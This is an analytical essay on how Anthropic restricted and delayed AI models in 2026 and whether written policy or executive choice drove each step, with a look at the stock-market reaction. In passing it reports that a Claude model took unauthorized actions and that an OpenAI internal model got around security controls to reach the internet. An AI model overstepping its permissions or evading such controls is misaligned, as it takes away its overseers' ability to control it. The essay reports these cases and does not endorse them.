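On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. According to The Next Web, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws by itself during internal tests. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, to help them secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI judged that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

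No clause in Anthropic's policy appears to have required this restriction. Version 3.0 had taken effect six weeks earlier, and its thresholds concerned weapons, misaligned models and automated research, not hacking. It required delay only in two competitive situations. The restriction can therefore be coded, with moderate confidence, as an executive choice that changed the conditions of release. The policy gives deployment decisions to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, so they probably made this one.

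As with Astra, a shortage of computing power or a wish for publicity may have played a part, but unlike the jump in hacking ability, neither explains why Anthropic favoured organizations with software to defend.

On 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A coder should divide these safeguards by subject. Anthropic's policy already required protection against help with known chemical and biological weapons, so any safeguards against such help were obligatory, while safeguards against hacking were voluntary.

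The restriction kept this class of model from the public for at most 63 days, since Anthropic may have needed part of that time to finish Fable 5 anyway.

OpenAI had a written cyber threshold for Astra and Anthropic had none for Mythos, yet both companies gave defenders access first and then released a version with limits to the public. OpenAI's threshold may therefore have influenced Astra's terms less than the company's account suggests, because Anthropic had adopted similar terms five months earlier without one. OpenAI may also have copied an approach that had worked for Anthropic. In that case, the threshold could have required OpenAI to act, but the terms would have come from Anthropic's launch.

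### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Anthropic had already stopped some training that summer. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed. The November decisions differed because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted the training delay.

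Amodei announced a training delay and a separate release pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a six-week delay in a model's public release, but in the essay the six weeks apply only to training.

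| Step | How long | Reason Amodei gave |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment |
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models |
| Delay full internal use of one frontier model | No length given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring |
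| Wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | To limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors |

Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A model that hasn't begun pre-training is far from release, so the six-week delay affects a future launch. The release pause affects models that already exist, and Amodei wrote that it had pushed back some launches. A coder should enter "changed date" for those launches now. The model whose pre-training is on hold should be coded "unknown", because Anthropic might recover some of the six weeks later.

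Amodei also moved staff. Nolan reports that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run the models, had moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These moves are expensive and harder to fake than a change of schedule.

### Whether a rule lay behind the November delay

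Amodei calls the steps "voluntary and unilateral", and the current policy supports this description of the training delay. Meeting the threshold for automated research on 10 November obliged the company to work on security and alignment but not to stop training. The delay was meant to make time for the same kind of work, though, so the threshold may have influenced the decision to delay.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Nine months later, it voluntarily took a similar step, which the promise might have required. The Next Web quoted Kaplan as explaining the February change by saying that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now seems willing to act alone but unwilling to commit to doing so in advance.

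The release pause is closer to a rule, because classifiers are part of the weapons protections that the policy requires Anthropic to maintain. If the new models had weakened those protections, releasing them would have broken the policy. But Amodei wrote that the classifiers fell short of the standard "that we believe more capable models require", which sounds like a judgement that the written minimum was too low. An analyst can't tell how much the rule contributed to the pause without knowing which kinds of misuse the classifiers missed.

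The training delay could also have been partly ordinary scheduling. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. That is plausible, since Anthropic staff have resigned publicly over safety, but it isn't proof. A training schedule from October or records of how Anthropic used its chips in November and December would settle the matter.

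Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But how far a delay sets a company back depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. Anthropic therefore stood to fall less far behind than if its main competitor had trained without interruption.

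The delay may also do little to slow the arrival of dangerous abilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a computer model to estimate that the 42-day delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Much of the lost time is recovered because research continues while pre-training is delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

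By the same estimates, the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to each new frontier model and its effects can accumulate. It would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland's group favours pausing AI research altogether. But the reason for the small figure is sound, since delaying one stage of development slows the whole process much less than the length of the delay suggests.

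### The rise in Anthropic's shares

Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7 percent higher on 30 November, according to Nolan, and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to ABC News. The rise suggests that investors do not always punish caution.

A common way to judge such a move is to subtract the market's return on the same day. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent that Monday, so Anthropic's shares gained about 14.4 percentage points more than the market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reports that they had also risen almost 11 percent in the previous session, when the Nasdaq rose 2.31 percent. That is a difference of about 8.7 points on a day when no essay was published. Monday was only the seventh day of trading since the listing, which is too few to establish what a normal movement looks like.

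Other news could also have moved the price. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, but investors may have taken them as a sign of how powerful its models were. In the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 정 (2026) attributes the rise to confidence in the company's safety measures and to bargain hunting, because the shares had fallen below their offering price of $83 the week before.

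The rise in the share price is good evidence that investors didn't see the announcement as a disaster. It doesn't show that they rewarded the delay, since the shares might have risen further without it. It is also weak evidence of how they would react to a six-month delay, or to one that OpenAI used to win Anthropic's customers. Still, executives who expected an immediate penalty for announcing caution now have one case in which none appeared, which may make the next delay easier to propose.

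### Restraint by rule and by executive choice

| Episode | Written rule | Executive choice | Probable outcome without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ASL-3 safeguards if the model crossed the threshold | To test for longer than staff proposed | Some testing, perhaps after launch |
| Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 unless Anthropic could rule out the danger | To prepare the safeguards early | Release with lighter safeguards |
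| Mythos Preview | None found for hacking | To admit only selected organizations | The same |
| November release pause | Possibly the duty to keep up weapons protections | To set a higher standard for classifiers | Unclear |
| November training delay | None that required it | To delay by at least six weeks | Probably the same |

Discretion has two advantages in these cases. It let Anthropic restrict Mythos quickly, without first writing a cyber threshold and getting the board to approve it. It also let the company hold the model back when its policy did not require it to.

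The other is judgement. The 72-hour plan for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have satisfied a rule requiring bioweapons tests before launch, although Amodei could see that exhausted people would test badly. A longer mandatory testing period might fix this but waste time on harmless models. Executives can also weigh several dangers together, as Amodei did in November with security, alignment and misuse, whereas a policy usually covers each in a separate clause.

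The main weakness of discretion is that an executive can withdraw restraint as easily as he imposed it. Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but nobody outside the company can check whether it is satisfied. If Amodei restarts pre-training with the security work half finished, he will have broken no rule, and an employee who objected would have no clause to cite. California couldn't fine Anthropic under its law on safety frameworks, because the delay isn't part of a safety framework.

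Staff help to enforce written rules. Bloomberg Businessweek noted in 2025 that Anthropic had hired at least half a dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI, some of whom had criticized former employers for abandoning safety commitments. Such people can accuse a chief executive of breaking a published promise, which is much harder to do if he never made one.

Discretion may also fail when restraint would put a lab at the greatest disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term setback to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act in ways that aren't obvious. The cases here fit that view, though they can't confirm it. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by a few days, and postponed pre-training after its main rival had slowed down. As the writer Matthew Yglesias told Bloomberg Businessweek,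 "If you're racing, it's hard to be safe", even for people acting in good faith.

Rules can also be revoked, as the February rewrite showed, but that rewrite needed the board's approval, whereas management can end the November delay alone. Publicity reduces this difference, since Amodei would face awkward questions if he quietly resumed in December, but critics can only compare his conduct with an essay.

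Anthropic could keep its executives' ability to pause quickly while making pauses harder to end. The policy could let the chief executive or the scaling officer start a pause alone, but require the board's approval and a published explanation to end it. Whoever started the pause would also write down what had to improve. Amodei could still have delayed pre-training in November, but in January the directors would have had to compare the company's security and alignment with a standard written before the pressure to resume had built up. Executives might hesitate to start a pause they couldn't end alone. Letting any pause of less than two weeks lapse automatically would reduce that risk, and would have left Amodei free to give the testers in Santa Cruz their extra days.
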